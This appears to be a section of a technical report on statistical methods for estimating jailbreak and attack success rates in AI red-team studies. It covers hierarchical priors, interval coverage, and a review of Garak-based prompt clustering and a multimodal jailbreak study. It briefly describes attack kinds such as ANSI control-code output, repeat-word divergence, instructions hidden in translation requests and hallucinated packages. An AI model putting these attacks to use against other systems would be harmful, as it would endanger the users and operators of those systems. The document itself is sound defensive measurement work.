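Every standard deviation in the logistic model needs a prior. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. It favours modest variation among groups and makes very large values unlikely without excluding them. Carpenter uses a scale of 1, which puts 95% of the prior probability on standard deviations below 1.96.

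Luettgau and colleagues use a scale of 0.1 for the differences among subject domains in two of their examples, and describe the priors in the first as mildly informative. A prior with this scale puts 95% of its probability on standard deviations below 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.2 and the average rate is 20%, families within one standard deviation of the middle have rates between about 17% and 23%. The first example has 1,257 answers in one domain and 6,768 in the other, so the data can overcome the prior. A red-team study with 20 attempts per family may have too little data to do so, in which case its families would look more alike than they are.

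A prior can also be too wide. A normal prior for *α* with a standard deviation of 10, which may look neutral, puts almost two thirds of its probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%. Analysts can find such problems with a prior predictive check, in which they draw values from the priors, simulate whole studies from them and judge whether the results are plausible.

With only six families, critics are partly right that the prior decides the answer. Carpenter's prior for *κ* allows only values above 1 and gives more probability to smaller ones. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026), a study of childcare enrolment, uses a prior with most of its probability between 0.4 and 140. With *μ* held at 20%, the estimate for Family F is 60% under Carpenter's prior and 56% under the childcare study's. For the new family with two successes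 in two attempts, the estimates are 59% and 49%.

Those differences are tolerable, but some priors distort the estimates far more. For benchmark tasks, Longjohn and colleagues give the two parameters of the Beta distribution exponential priors with a mean of 10,000 each, to allow a wide range of values. The expected *κ* is therefore around 20,000. With this prior, nearly all the posterior probability for the six families would fall on values of *κ* in the thousands, and all six estimates would be close to 20%, including Family F's. The prior suits tests with thousands of questions per task, but here it would outweigh the data.

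In another simulation from the same paper, the prior decides the comparison between two models. Their results differ on only one of three tasks, by 15 correct answers out of 200. A bootstrap interval for the difference, calculated by resampling the data, includes zero. The hierarchical model's interval excludes zero and correctly favours model B. But the prior for model B is equivalent to 2,100 successes and 1,900 failures, compared with 2,000 of each for model A. With equal priors, the hierarchical model's interval would also have included zero.

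When data are very sparse, the choice of prior matters. Tak and colleagues use a deliberately vague prior that doesn't add up to a probability of 1. With this prior and no predictors, the posterior is a valid probability distribution only if at least two groups have results other than 0% or 100%. The Claude Code test that had no successes in any of its 72 scenarios doesn't meet this condition. A prior that adds up to 1 would give a valid posterior, but that posterior would depend heavily on which prior was chosen.

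The best reply to the objection is to repeat the analysis with several reasonable priors and report how much the conclusions change. Earlier data can also help. *HSPR* (2026), a method for recovering software-agent benchmark scores from partial results, selects *κ* from source data instead of estimating it from the system under test. When a study has only two or three target models, it is often simplest to estimate a separate rate for each and not estimate their spread.

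### Fitting the model and checking the result

The full posterior has no simple formula, so software usually samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm starts from one set of parameter values and repeatedly moves to another, following rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. After a warm-up period, the visited values serve as the samples. Luettgau and colleagues run the algorithm four times, as four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up steps followed by 2,000 to 4,000 more.

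Hierarchical models are difficult to sample from because their posterior is shaped like a funnel. When the standard deviation among families is close to zero, all the family effects must also be close to zero, and when it is large, they can range widely. Steps that suit the wide part of the funnel are too large for the narrow part, so the sampling algorithm may miss the region where the families are nearly alike.

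The usual remedy is the non-centred form. The algorithm draws *z* from a standard normal distribution and calculates the family effect as *σz*, instead of drawing the effect directly from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The model is the same, but *z* is independent of *σ* under the prior, which removes much of the funnel. This form works best when each group has little data, but the original form can be more efficient when each group has plenty.

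In Carpenter's example, the original form produced 87 divergences, which are warnings that the algorithm has failed to follow the shape of the posterior. Its 10,000 draws contained only as much information about *σ* as 236 independent draws. Switching to the non-centred form and using smaller steps raised the equivalent number of independent draws to 3,634.

Analysts check these two diagnostics along with R-hat, which compares variation between chains with variation within them. R-hat should be very close to 1. A higher value means the chains have not settled on the same distribution.

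These diagnostics only show that the algorithm has found the posterior. A model can pass them all and still fit the data badly, so the analyst also needs a posterior predictive check. This involves simulating new studies from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one. For red-team data, useful comparisons include the number of families with no successes and the highest rate in any family. With *μ* at 20% and *κ* at 2.4, about a third of simulated six-family studies contain at least one family with 13 or more successes, so Family F is unusual but doesn't contradict the model.

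### Comparing many families at once

Six families allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and a study with more families or several target models can have hundreds. Testing each at the 5% level produces false alarms. With eight independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but also makes real differences harder to detect.

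Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model usually makes corrections for comparing many groups unnecessary. They say two groups almost never have exactly the same true rate, so guarding against false rejections of "no difference" is the wrong goal, and they worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. They also point out that partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, while the classical corrections leave them in place and widen the intervals.

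They show the effect in a model with normal distributions and equally precise groups. Let *v* be the sampling variance of each group's own estimate and *τ*² the true variance among groups. Pooling multiplies the usual test statistic for a difference between two groups by

1 / √(1 + *v*/*τ*²)

The factor is always below 1, and it approaches zero when the groups hardly differ. Pooling narrows the intervals, but it shrinks the gaps between estimates by a larger proportion, so fewer differences are large relative to their uncertainty.

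Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on coaching programmes in eight schools. They drew the true effects from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the estimates had standard errors of 9 to 18 points. They compared all 28 pairs of schools in each of 1,000 simulated studies.

| Result | Separate estimates | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
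| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant differences with the correct sign | 63% | 89% |

The simulations somewhat favour the hierarchical model because they draw the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. The hierarchical model is more reliable, but it also finds far fewer differences, including fewer real ones.

The amount of protection from pooling depends on the data. For the six families, the sampling variance is about 0.006 and the variance among families is about 0.05, so the factor is 0.94. Pooling therefore hardly changes the comparisons, which is reasonable if the families really differ as much as they seem to. But the estimate of the variance among families comes largely from Family F, and if it is too high, the model will correct the other five too little.

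The argument also requires that the groups measure the same kind of thing and that the model include every comparison the researchers considered. The model does not correct for trying several definitions of success and reporting the most striking result. Gelman and colleagues still accept classical corrections where many true effects may be zero, as in genetics, or nearly zero, as in a study of whether attractive parents have more daughters. Screening thousands of automatically generated prompt endings, most of them useless, is closer to the genetics case.

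### Are attack families alike enough to pool?

Partial pooling toward a common mean assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning the analyst has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect a higher rate in one group than in another. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) assumes this about towns to estimate their crime rates. The assumption is harder to defend for attack families, because anyone in the field would expect a computer-optimised attack on the target to succeed more often than a plain request. Pooling the two would make the optimised attack look weaker and the plain request look more effective.

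The standard solution is to include the known difference in the model. If a variable records whether a family uses automated optimisation, the model pulls each family toward the average for its own type, and only the remaining deviations need to be exchangeable. Gelman and colleagues do this with eight cognitive tests, adding variables for the child's age at testing and for whether the test measures verbal skill. They also warn against treating the 120 combinations of outcome, treatment and subgroup as exchangeable groups.

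This works well with thirty families but poorly with six, where one added variable may leave only two or three families of each type. It also can't correct for how the techniques were selected. Researchers tend to include techniques that have already worked somewhere, so the prediction for a "new family" applies only to another technique chosen in the same way.

### When pooling hides a dangerous family

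The most serious objection for security work is that pulling unusual results toward the average may hide the one attack that matters. The model lowers Family F's estimate by only five percentage points, but this is because F had 20 attempts and its own result made the estimated spread between families large.

Suppose instead that the study had contained only Families A to E, whose average rate is 11% and whose estimated *κ* is about 21. A new technique then succeeds in all three attempts. The formula gives it a success rate of (3 + 2.3)/(3 + 21), or about 22%. A full analysis would include the new family when estimating *κ* and would therefore pull its estimate less toward the average, but a reader who saw only the pooled estimate could still overlook an attack that had worked in every attempt.

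The shape of the assumed distribution also affects how far extreme estimates are pulled in. In the baseball data, the Beta version pulled Clemente's 40% down to 32%, and a normal distribution on the logit scale pulled it to 29%. He hit 35% for the rest of the season, so both versions pulled too far. The Beta estimate was still closer than the raw 40%, but the logit estimate was not. A distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's *t*, allows for occasional extreme groups and pulls them in less.

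Part of the remedy is to estimate the probability that a family, or any family, exceeds a dangerous success rate, which the posterior draws provide directly. A security team usually needs this probability rather than the best guess for each family. For Family F, the probability of a success rate above 50% is about 84% with a *κ* of 2.4, against 91% without pooling, and either figure would justify action.

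These probabilities also depend on the model. Carpenter calculated the probability that at least one of the 18 players had a true ability above 35%. It was about 60% in the Beta version and 25% in the logit version, while complete pooling gave 0% and no pooling gave 99%. A report should therefore show pooled estimates next to the raw counts, and a technique with unusually high success over few attempts should be tested more. Pooling is irrelevant when the purpose is only to prove that a weakness exists.

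### Mixed models without priors

Much of the benefit comes from the hierarchical structure, which doesn't require Bayesian methods. A frequentist mixed model has the same varying effects, but it estimates their standard deviations without priors, by maximum likelihood or a related method, and is quicker to fit. Luettgau and colleagues include this option in their decision chart for analysts who have grouped data and don't want to use prior knowledge. With many groups and plenty of attempts, the two approaches usually give nearly the same answers.

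Maximum-likelihood and Bayesian analyses differ most when there are few groups. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variation among groups can then be exactly zero, even if the groups really differ. This happens in the original eight schools data, where Gelman and colleagues report a best single estimate of zero. An analyst who plugs in that value gets complete pooling, with the same estimated effect for every school. The Bayesian analysis averages over all plausible values of the variation, most of which are above zero, so it keeps some differences among the schools' estimates.

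The Bayesian version also makes it easier to calculate the uncertainty in a difference in average rates, a ranking or a prediction for a new family. Frequentist analysts can often get intervals for these quantities by simulation, but they need to account for the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviations, which simple plug-in methods ignore.

Neither approach guarantees accurate intervals in small samples, so Tak and colleagues judge their Bayesian intervals by a frequentist standard. Their software simulates many data sets from the fitted model, analyses each one and counts how often the intervals contain the true group rates. Because the simulated data follow the model's assumptions, this check can reveal intervals that are too narrow but not a wrong assumption about how attack families vary.

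## Tests where the true answer is known

Researchers can't check whether an interval from a real study contains the true success rate, because they don't know that rate. They therefore test interval methods on data where they do know it. Some choose a true rate, simulate thousands of studies with it and count how often a method's interval contains it. Others take a large pool of real results, treat the score on the whole pool as the truth and draw many small samples from it. The tests that involve AI systems measure capabilities such as mathematics and programming. None of them uses attacks, so applying their results to red teaming means assuming that they also hold for attack data.

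### Independent attempts

Bowyer and colleagues ran the best-known simulations for AI evaluation. In each experiment they drew 100 true success rates, then simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 data sets. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds, and coverage changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

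The simplest experiment spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 100% and made the questions independent. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior with a flat prior came close to 95% at every sample size.

The experiment could hardly have shown poor coverage for the Beta posterior, because the true rates came from the same flat distribution that the analysis used as its prior. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior probability for every possible data set. When the true rates come from the prior and the data follow the assumed model, average coverage must therefore be 95%. The experiment is a fair test only of the other methods.

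In a second, more informative set of simulations, Bowyer and colleagues kept the flat prior but drew the true rates from narrower distributions centred on 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded quickly with more data.

A method can have good average coverage but poor coverage at some success rates, and for red teaming the rates near zero matter most. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested the methods at 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated data sets per setting. The simulations support the default choices in evalstats, a free software package for small AI evaluations.

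| Interval for one success rate | Average coverage | Worst setting | 15 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 94.7% |

The worst settings are easy to reproduce by hand. If the true rate is 2% and a study makes ten attempts, it finds no successes 82% of the time, and the usual interval then runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. The Beta posterior interval contains 2% when there are no successes, but after one success it starts at 2.3%, so its coverage is about 82%. The Wilson interval starts at 1.8% after one success, and its coverage is about 98%. For a single technique with a low success rate and very few attempts, the Wilson interval, a simple frequentist method, is therefore better than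 the Beta posterior interval.

Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results. The usual formula did better there, at 90.6%, presumably because fewer of the real scores were close to 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval reached 95.8% and the Beta posterior 95.9%. The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and many attack families in red-team studies would have fewer than that.

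### Clustered attempts

For clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues generated each simulated study from the beta-binomial model described earlier. They drew its average rate *μ* and concentration *κ* from these priors:

*μ* ~ Beta(1, 1)

*κ* ~ Gamma(1, 1)

The Gamma(1, 1) distribution has a mean of 1 and puts 95% of its probability below 3. Since *ρ* = 1/(*κ* + 1), the intraclass correlation exceeds 0.25 in 95% of the simulated studies, and its median is about 0.59. The simulated clustering is therefore heavy, and the six attack families, with an estimated *ρ* of 0.295, would be among the milder cases.

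Only the Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all sample sizes. Methods that ignored the clusters had the wrong coverage, as did the clustered standard error in small samples. But the data were generated from exactly that Bayesian model and its priors, so its coverage was again bound to be right. The comparison also left out the usual corrections to the clustered standard error for few clusters.

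The checks with mismatched priors help only in part, because Bowyer and colleagues changed how *μ* was chosen but always drew *κ* from the Gamma(1, 1) distribution that the analysis assumed. They drew *μ* from the three narrower distributions, and then fixed it at 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage throughout, while the other methods still performed poorly in small samples.

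This experiment doesn't test a mismatch between the prior for the spread and the real spread, which is the mismatch that matters most for a study with few attack families, because the prior has the most influence there. If the real families were nearly alike, with a *κ* of 50, the Gamma(1, 1) prior would pull the estimate toward larger differences between them and probably make the interval for the average too wide. A prior that favors small differences would make the interval too narrow when the families differ. An interval that is too narrow is the more dangerous error, and this experiment can't show how large that error would be.

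Good coverage depends more on accounting for clusters than on using Bayesian methods. *A Bayesian framework for multilevel data under model mis-specification* (2026) simulated clustered data, varying the number of clusters, their size and how much they differed. A Bayesian regression with flat priors and no clusters had poor coverage, as did an ordinary Bayesian bootstrap. Coverage for a Bayesian bootstrap that accounted for the clusters stayed above 90% in every setting and came closer to the nominal level as the number and size of the clusters increased.

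### Comparing two systems

A red team often wants to know which of two models is easier to attack. Bowyer and colleagues first simulated two models with unrelated success rates on separate sets of questions. In small samples, the usual interval for the difference in success rates contained the true value far too rarely. Fisher's exact test gives an interval for the ratio of the two models' odds, and this interval contained the true value too often. With three questions per model, 43.5% of the Fisher intervals were infinitely wide, and even with 100 questions 1.9% were. The Bayesian intervals did well for both the difference and the odds ratio, although the simulation again drew the true rates from the prior.

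In the paired experiment, both models answered the same questions. For each question, the simulation drew two correlated normal scores, one per model, and counted a model as correct if its score was above zero. The correlation was usually positive, as one would expect when some questions are hard for both models. In small samples, the intervals from every non-Bayesian method compared contained the true value less often than they should. With fixed true rates, the paired Bayesian interval and the usual paired interval performed almost identically when the models were equally good, and the Bayesian interval performed better as the gap between the models grew.

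Arawjo's simulations suggest that Bowyer and colleagues left out the best frequentist methods for small paired comparisons, so these comparisons may not need Bayesian methods. One of the omitted methods is the Bonett–Price interval, which adds a small constant to the counts of questions on which the models disagree and then applies a formula much like the usual one.

| Interval for a paired difference | Average coverage | Worst setting | False positives | Real differences found |
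|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues | 97.4% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

The first two methods are nearly equivalent. Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because its worst case is better, but Bonett–Price is also more conservative and detects fewer real differences. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. The likely cause is the software, which draws 10,000 sets of values from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the data. As the data grow, fewer of those draws fit. MCMC sampling would avoid this problem.

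These comparisons all treat the questions as independent. If a red team tries ten variants of each base prompt on two models, neither the Bonett–Price interval nor this Bayesian method accounts for the similarity among variants. The evalstats simulations include no clustered items, so they can't show how much worse the methods perform on such data.

Longjohn and colleagues provide much weaker evidence with an example in which a hierarchical model correctly favours model B and a bootstrap does not. The priors helped the hierarchical model, and a single constructed data set can't measure coverage. Model B's true advantage, averaged over the three tasks, is 0.8 percentage points, which both intervals contain. The bootstrap interval runs from 5.9 points in B's favour to 1.0 in A's, and the hierarchical interval runs from 2.1 to 0.3 points in B's favour.

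The bootstrap and the hierarchical model gave nearly the same results on a large image benchmark with 19 tasks, for which Longjohn and colleagues reconstructed the individual answers from published accuracies. Both methods estimated a difference of 0.3 points between the two leading models, with an interval of −0.1 to 0.8 from the bootstrap and −0.3 to 0.9 from the hierarchical model. Every task had at least 711 test images, so each task's estimate was already precise and pooling changed little. Red-team studies seldom have that much data per group.

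### Few clusters and rare successes

When a study has only a few clusters, estimates of how much they differ are poor, and different methods give different results. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) compared Bayesian multilevel models with maximum likelihood in simulations. For the coefficients that vary between clusters, the Bayesian models had better coverage and less bias, mainly in small samples. They also detected real cluster-level effects more often. However, the paper accepts false-positive rates of up to 10% for a 5% test, which is a loose standard. Its outcomes are also continuous measurements rather than successes and failures.

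*Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models* (2025) simulated studies with success-or-failure outcomes and pooled as few as five at a time. A medical study plays the same part here as an attack family, in that each has its own rate and the aim is to estimate the average. A standard method that works with each study's summary estimate produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely. Adding more studies made this worse, because the method is biased for such data and its intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

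A frequentist mixed model with a Bartlett correction kept its nominal coverage in every setting, including those with five studies. The correction adjusts the likelihood-ratio test for small samples. The model's intervals were slightly wider than those of the other methods, which is appropriate with five groups. Bowyer and colleagues had written that they knew of no readily available frequentist method for clustered data of this kind. This result shows that, at least for the overall average, an interval doesn't require priors, even with very few groups.

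Sparse data can also make a model impossible to fit properly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested a beta-binomial model that estimates a language model's error rates from repeated ratings of the same items. With 250 items and three ratings each, the maximum-likelihood fit gave no usable standard errors in about half of the simulated data sets. The paper calculates coverage from only the other half. An analyst can't discard a real data set because the fit failed, so leaving out failed fits can make the method's coverage look better than it would be in practice.

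Hierarchical models can estimate low rates reasonably well when samples are large. *More with Less* (2026) simulated 1,000 labour surveys with about 18,000 respondents each and used a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate results for ten areas and the whole country. Intervals for unemployment, the rarest outcome, contained the true value 97.7% of the time on average. The typical estimate for an area was off by 4% of the true value, but the worst area estimate in each survey was off by 18% on average. Intervals for hours worked contained the true value in every area of every survey, so they were wider than necessary.

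A small red-team study of a well-defended model has both few clusters and few successes, a combination that none of these simulations tests. The beta-binomial model gives a rough idea of the difficulty. With six attack families, 20 attempts per family, an average success rate of 2% and the *κ* of 2.4 estimated earlier, about half of studies would have no successes at all, compared with 9% if the attempts were independent. In those studies, the clustered standard error is zero and its interval misses the true rate. Its coverage therefore can't exceed about 50%, whatever correction it uses for the number of clusters. A Bayesian model would still produce an interval, but the prior would largely determine its upper end.

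### Small samples from a pool of real results

Because real results may not follow the formula used to simulate data, Qiu drew small tests from a large pool of real answers. One model produced the pool by answering each problem 64 times. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics set in which each template yields many variants with different names and numbers. For each design, Qiu drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty. The designs differed only in how many templates the problems came from.

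| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, assuming independence | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that assumed independence were 13 to 14 points wide in every design. They were too wide in the first row, where each test used a large part of the pool of templates. In the last row the score varied more than three times as much, so the intervals missed the true score half the time.

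The last column shows a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates instead of single problems and so needs no estimate of *ρ*. Its coverage is good with 50 templates but falls to 85% with ten. Qiu also drew samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The cluster bootstrap interval contained the true value 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. With two, each resample contains the first repository twice, the second twice or one of each.

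In that extreme case of a single repository, ignoring the clusters worked much better, with 83% coverage. Tasks from one repository resemble each other only slightly, so treating them as independent did limited harm, while estimating their similarity from one cluster made the interval unreliable. A clustered method may therefore do worse than no correction in a red-team study with two or three attack families, although attacks within a family are more alike than these tasks, so ignoring the clusters would do more harm there than it did here.

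Qiu corrects for this by estimating *ρ* from data outside the test. For the mathematics problems, a pilot with variants of 15 other questions gave a *ρ* of 0.74. With ten problems per template, this multiplies the standard error by 2.77, from about 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the true value of 9.2. The widened intervals covered the truth 93% to 98% of the time in the clustered mathematics designs and 94% to 95% of the time on SWE-bench, even with one repository. Much smaller pilots still helped, and one with six questions gave 90% coverage for the ten-template design.

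The remedy did not work when the measure was success within 16 tries, which is closer to what many red-team studies report. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Across different random pilots, the estimate of *ρ* for this measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, so the widening factor was often far off. A pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 88% with 20 templates and 82% with ten. Qiu suspects that the simple factor may also leave out features of the sampling design that matter more for repeated tries, but could not separate this effect from the error in estimating *ρ*.

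Qiu's first version of the analysis gave better results, 87% and 80%. In that version, easier and harder versions of the same question appeared in both the pilot and the test. But the pilot also contained about 35 distinct questions instead of 15, so the overlap may explain only part of the difference. The same kind of overlap would occur in red teaming if some rewordings of a base prompt were in the pilot and others were in the main study. Qiu also warns that *ρ* is specific to one combination of model and test, so a value from one target model may not suit the next.

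Hierarchical models do better with repeated attempts when the aim is to forecast beyond the data. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used a few attempts per task to predict how reliably each AI model would succeed over 60 attempts, then compared the predictions with results from 80 real attempts. The plain method treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate, so it assumes that a task solved in five out of five attempts never fails. The hierarchical method first estimates the distribution of success rates across tasks as a mixture of Beta distributions.

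With five attempts per task, the hierarchical method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 points on one data set, from 14.8 to 6.6 on a second, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on GPQA, a difficult science test with far more tasks. A single Beta distribution was enough for GPQA, so the method there was an ordinary beta-binomial model. On the two smaller data sets, however, the plain method was more accurate when the forecast covered no more attempts than the data already contained. On one of them, its error on one measure was 0.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the hierarchical method.

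### Prompts that nobody drew at random

In nearly all of these tests, a computer drew the questions or clusters at random from a known population. Red-teamers instead write prompts they expect to work, borrow techniques that worked elsewhere and drop those that fail. None of the interval methods in these comparisons corrects for this selection.

Suppose half of all techniques succeed 5% of the time and half succeed 35% of the time, so the average is 20%. Researchers who are three times as likely to pick a strong technique will see a rate of about 27.5%. If they try 24 techniques once each, the usual interval runs from about 10% to 45% and contains the true average, but if they try 600, it runs from 24% to 31% and excludes it. More data narrow the interval around the wrong value, and a hierarchical model would centre on that same value.

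*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) is the exception, because its test includes selection. It estimates the quality of a language model's answers from the feedback of a non-random sample of users. The authors fixed the true quality at 62.5% and simulated 50 patterns of response. They fitted a hierarchical model whose priors included the operator's knowledge about who tends to respond, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 cases. The errors of all the other methods, including a basic Bayesian model, grew steadily as selection became stronger.

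Even the successful model's estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 cases, with a median of 57.2%. Its intervals contained the true value in all 50 cases because the priors were deliberately wide. All the cases used the same population of answers, and a record of 50 out of 50 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

Tests with a known answer are therefore most useful for ruling methods out. An interval that misses the true value half the time when a computer picks the problems at random can't be trusted when an attacker picks them. But passing shows only that a method handles chance variation. Its stated 95% coverage applies to a real red-team study only if the model also describes how the prompts came to be in the data. The feedback model used outside information about who responds. A red team would need a comparable record of which techniques it considered, which it dropped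 and why.

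## Hierarchical models applied to real model tests

Simulations can show whether an interval method works when its assumptions hold, but checking whether those assumptions suit attacks requires real data. Several research groups fitted hierarchical or mixed models to attack results in 2025 and 2026. The most detailed guides to these models, from the UK AI Security Institute and NIST, take all their examples from capability tests such as coding and science questions.

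### Clustering prompts by their meaning

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) describes the application closest to a small red-team study. It uses prompts from Garak, a vulnerability scanner that sends a model large sets of attacks, many of them near-copies. The method groups similar prompts automatically, so nobody has to label them.

A small language model first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The number of clusters *S* among the *n* prompts is unknown, so it gets a prior:

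*B* ~ Binomial(50*n*, 0.01)

*S* = min(*n*, *B* + 1)

The expected number of clusters is about half the number of prompts. For a given number of clusters *S*, a standard algorithm starts with each prompt in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters until *S* remain. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, which has a flat Beta(1, 1) prior. The overall rate is the unweighted average of the cluster rates.

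The researchers approximate the posterior by importance sampling. They draw *S* from its prior, form the clusters, draw each cluster's rate from Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) and average the rates. They do this 10,000 times and weight each result by how probable the observed data are under that clustering. A clustering gets little weight if it groups prompts with very different success rates.

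They tested the method on two small research models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, sending each prompt 25 times. They chose four attacks that sometimes succeed:

- The ANSI attack tries to make the model output control codes that can disrupt other software.
- The repeat attack asks for one word for ever, which can make a model produce other text instead.
- The translation attack hides an instruction inside a request to translate something into French.
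- The package attack asks for JavaScript code and succeeds if the code relies on a package that doesn't exist.

To compare statistical models, Llewellyn and colleagues fitted each one to four fifths of the prompts and predicted the results for the rest. The score is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to the observed numbers of successes, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives the scores for Mamba. The third column, which is not from the paper, gives the score of a forecast that ignores the data and treats every number of successes from 0 to 25 as equally likely.

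| Attack | Prompts | Any count equally likely | One rate for all prompts | Clusters from embeddings | Clusters labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI | 58 | −189 | −566 | −133 | −115 |
| Repeat | 36 | −117 | −155 | −97 | −85 |
| Translation | 64 | −209 | −239 | −212 | −202 |
| Package | 64 | −209 | −98 | −55 | −52 |

The cluster model beats the single rate on all four attacks and comes close to the model that uses human labels. Across both target models, it reduces the average prediction error by 4% to 73%.

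### What the comparison leaves out

Much of this improvement reflects a weak baseline. With an overall rate of 31%, a single-rate model gives a probability of about one in five trillion to a prompt succeeding 25 times out of 25. The baseline scores very poorly on the ANSI attack because some ANSI prompts succeed far more often than others. The forecast that ignores the data accounts for 87% of the improvement on that attack. It also beats the embedding clusters in two of the eight combinations of attack and target model.

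The later version of the paper adds a baseline with a separate rate for each prompt, but this scores −558 on the ANSI attack, almost as badly as the single rate. With a flat prior, it should have made the forecast in the third column for an unseen prompt, which scores −189, so the researchers must have predicted unseen prompts from the average rate instead. The paper leaves out the comparison that matters for a red team, which is with an ordinary beta-binomial model that lets prompts differ without sorting them into clusters. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much the embeddings add.

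The test is also easier than predicting a new kind of attack. The researchers split the prompts into five parts and used the human labels to spread each group across them, so the data used for fitting usually included prompts similar to the held-out ones.

A second limitation is that equal cluster weights change the estimand. Suppose eight of ten prompts are copies of one that always works, and the other two are unrelated and always fail. The plain success rate is 80%, but the average over the three clusters is 33%. The 80% figure is better if the testers wrote eight copies because attackers often use that prompt, but 33% is more sensible if they wrote them because the first one had worked.

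The choice affects the published comparison. On the ANSI attack, the plain rates are 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The embedding clusters give 26% and 24%, while the human labels reverse the order, with 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia. Llewellyn and colleagues treat such changes as corrections, but a user who cares about the existing set of prompts would have no reason to prefer the new numbers. The estimand also varies within a single analysis, because an average over 12 clusters is a different quantity from an average over 30.

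The third problem is that the model pools data completely within clusters but not at all between them. Each cluster's rate has its own flat prior, and the model estimates no common distribution for the rates, so by this report's definition it is not really a hierarchical model.

Flat priors matter most when success is rare, because they pull every rate toward 50%. The package attack works about 4% of the time, but the baseline with a separate rate for each prompt estimates 7%. If a well-defended model resisted all 1,600 attempts with 64 prompts, that baseline would estimate a success rate of 3.7%, with an interval of about 3% to 5%. Merging the prompts into 20 equal clusters would lower the estimate to 1.2%, which is still high for a model that never failed. A beta-binomial model would pool data across prompts and so estimate rates close to zero.

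The intervals should also be read with caution. Once *S* is fixed, the only uncertainty left is about the rate in each cluster, and enough repeats would remove it. The interval therefore applies only to the clusters in the test and leaves out the chance variation in which clusters the testers included. Some published intervals are also narrower than the models imply. With 1,450 ANSI attempts on Mamba, the single-rate model should give an interval of about 0.29 to 0.33, but the paper lists 0.31 to 0.31.

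With 64 prompts, the prior for *S* that Llewellyn and colleagues call relatively diffuse puts about 95% of its probability between 22 and 44 clusters. They report that treating prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by up to 5.6 times, which would mean only 6 to 11 clusters. The prior makes such low numbers very unlikely, so a few of the 10,000 draws could get nearly all the weight. Sampling *S* is also unnecessary, because it has at most 64 possible values with one clustering for each, so a computer could calculate its posterior exactly.

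An earlier version, from October 2025, used the method to compare model designs across more systems. It found some evidence that Transformers, the standard design, were more vulnerable to the repeat attack than Mamba models trained on the same data. The method is useful for finding near-duplicates in a prompt set, but the evidence for its estimates and intervals is much weaker.

### A jailbreak study with 363 prompts

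In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) fitted a more conventional hierarchical model to a much larger set of attacks. Experienced red-teamers wrote 363 attack scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. The researchers sent both versions to four commercial models in English and Mexican Spanish, which produced 5,808 responses. Nine raters per language scored each response for harm, giving 52,272 ratings. Any score above the lowest counted as a successful attack.

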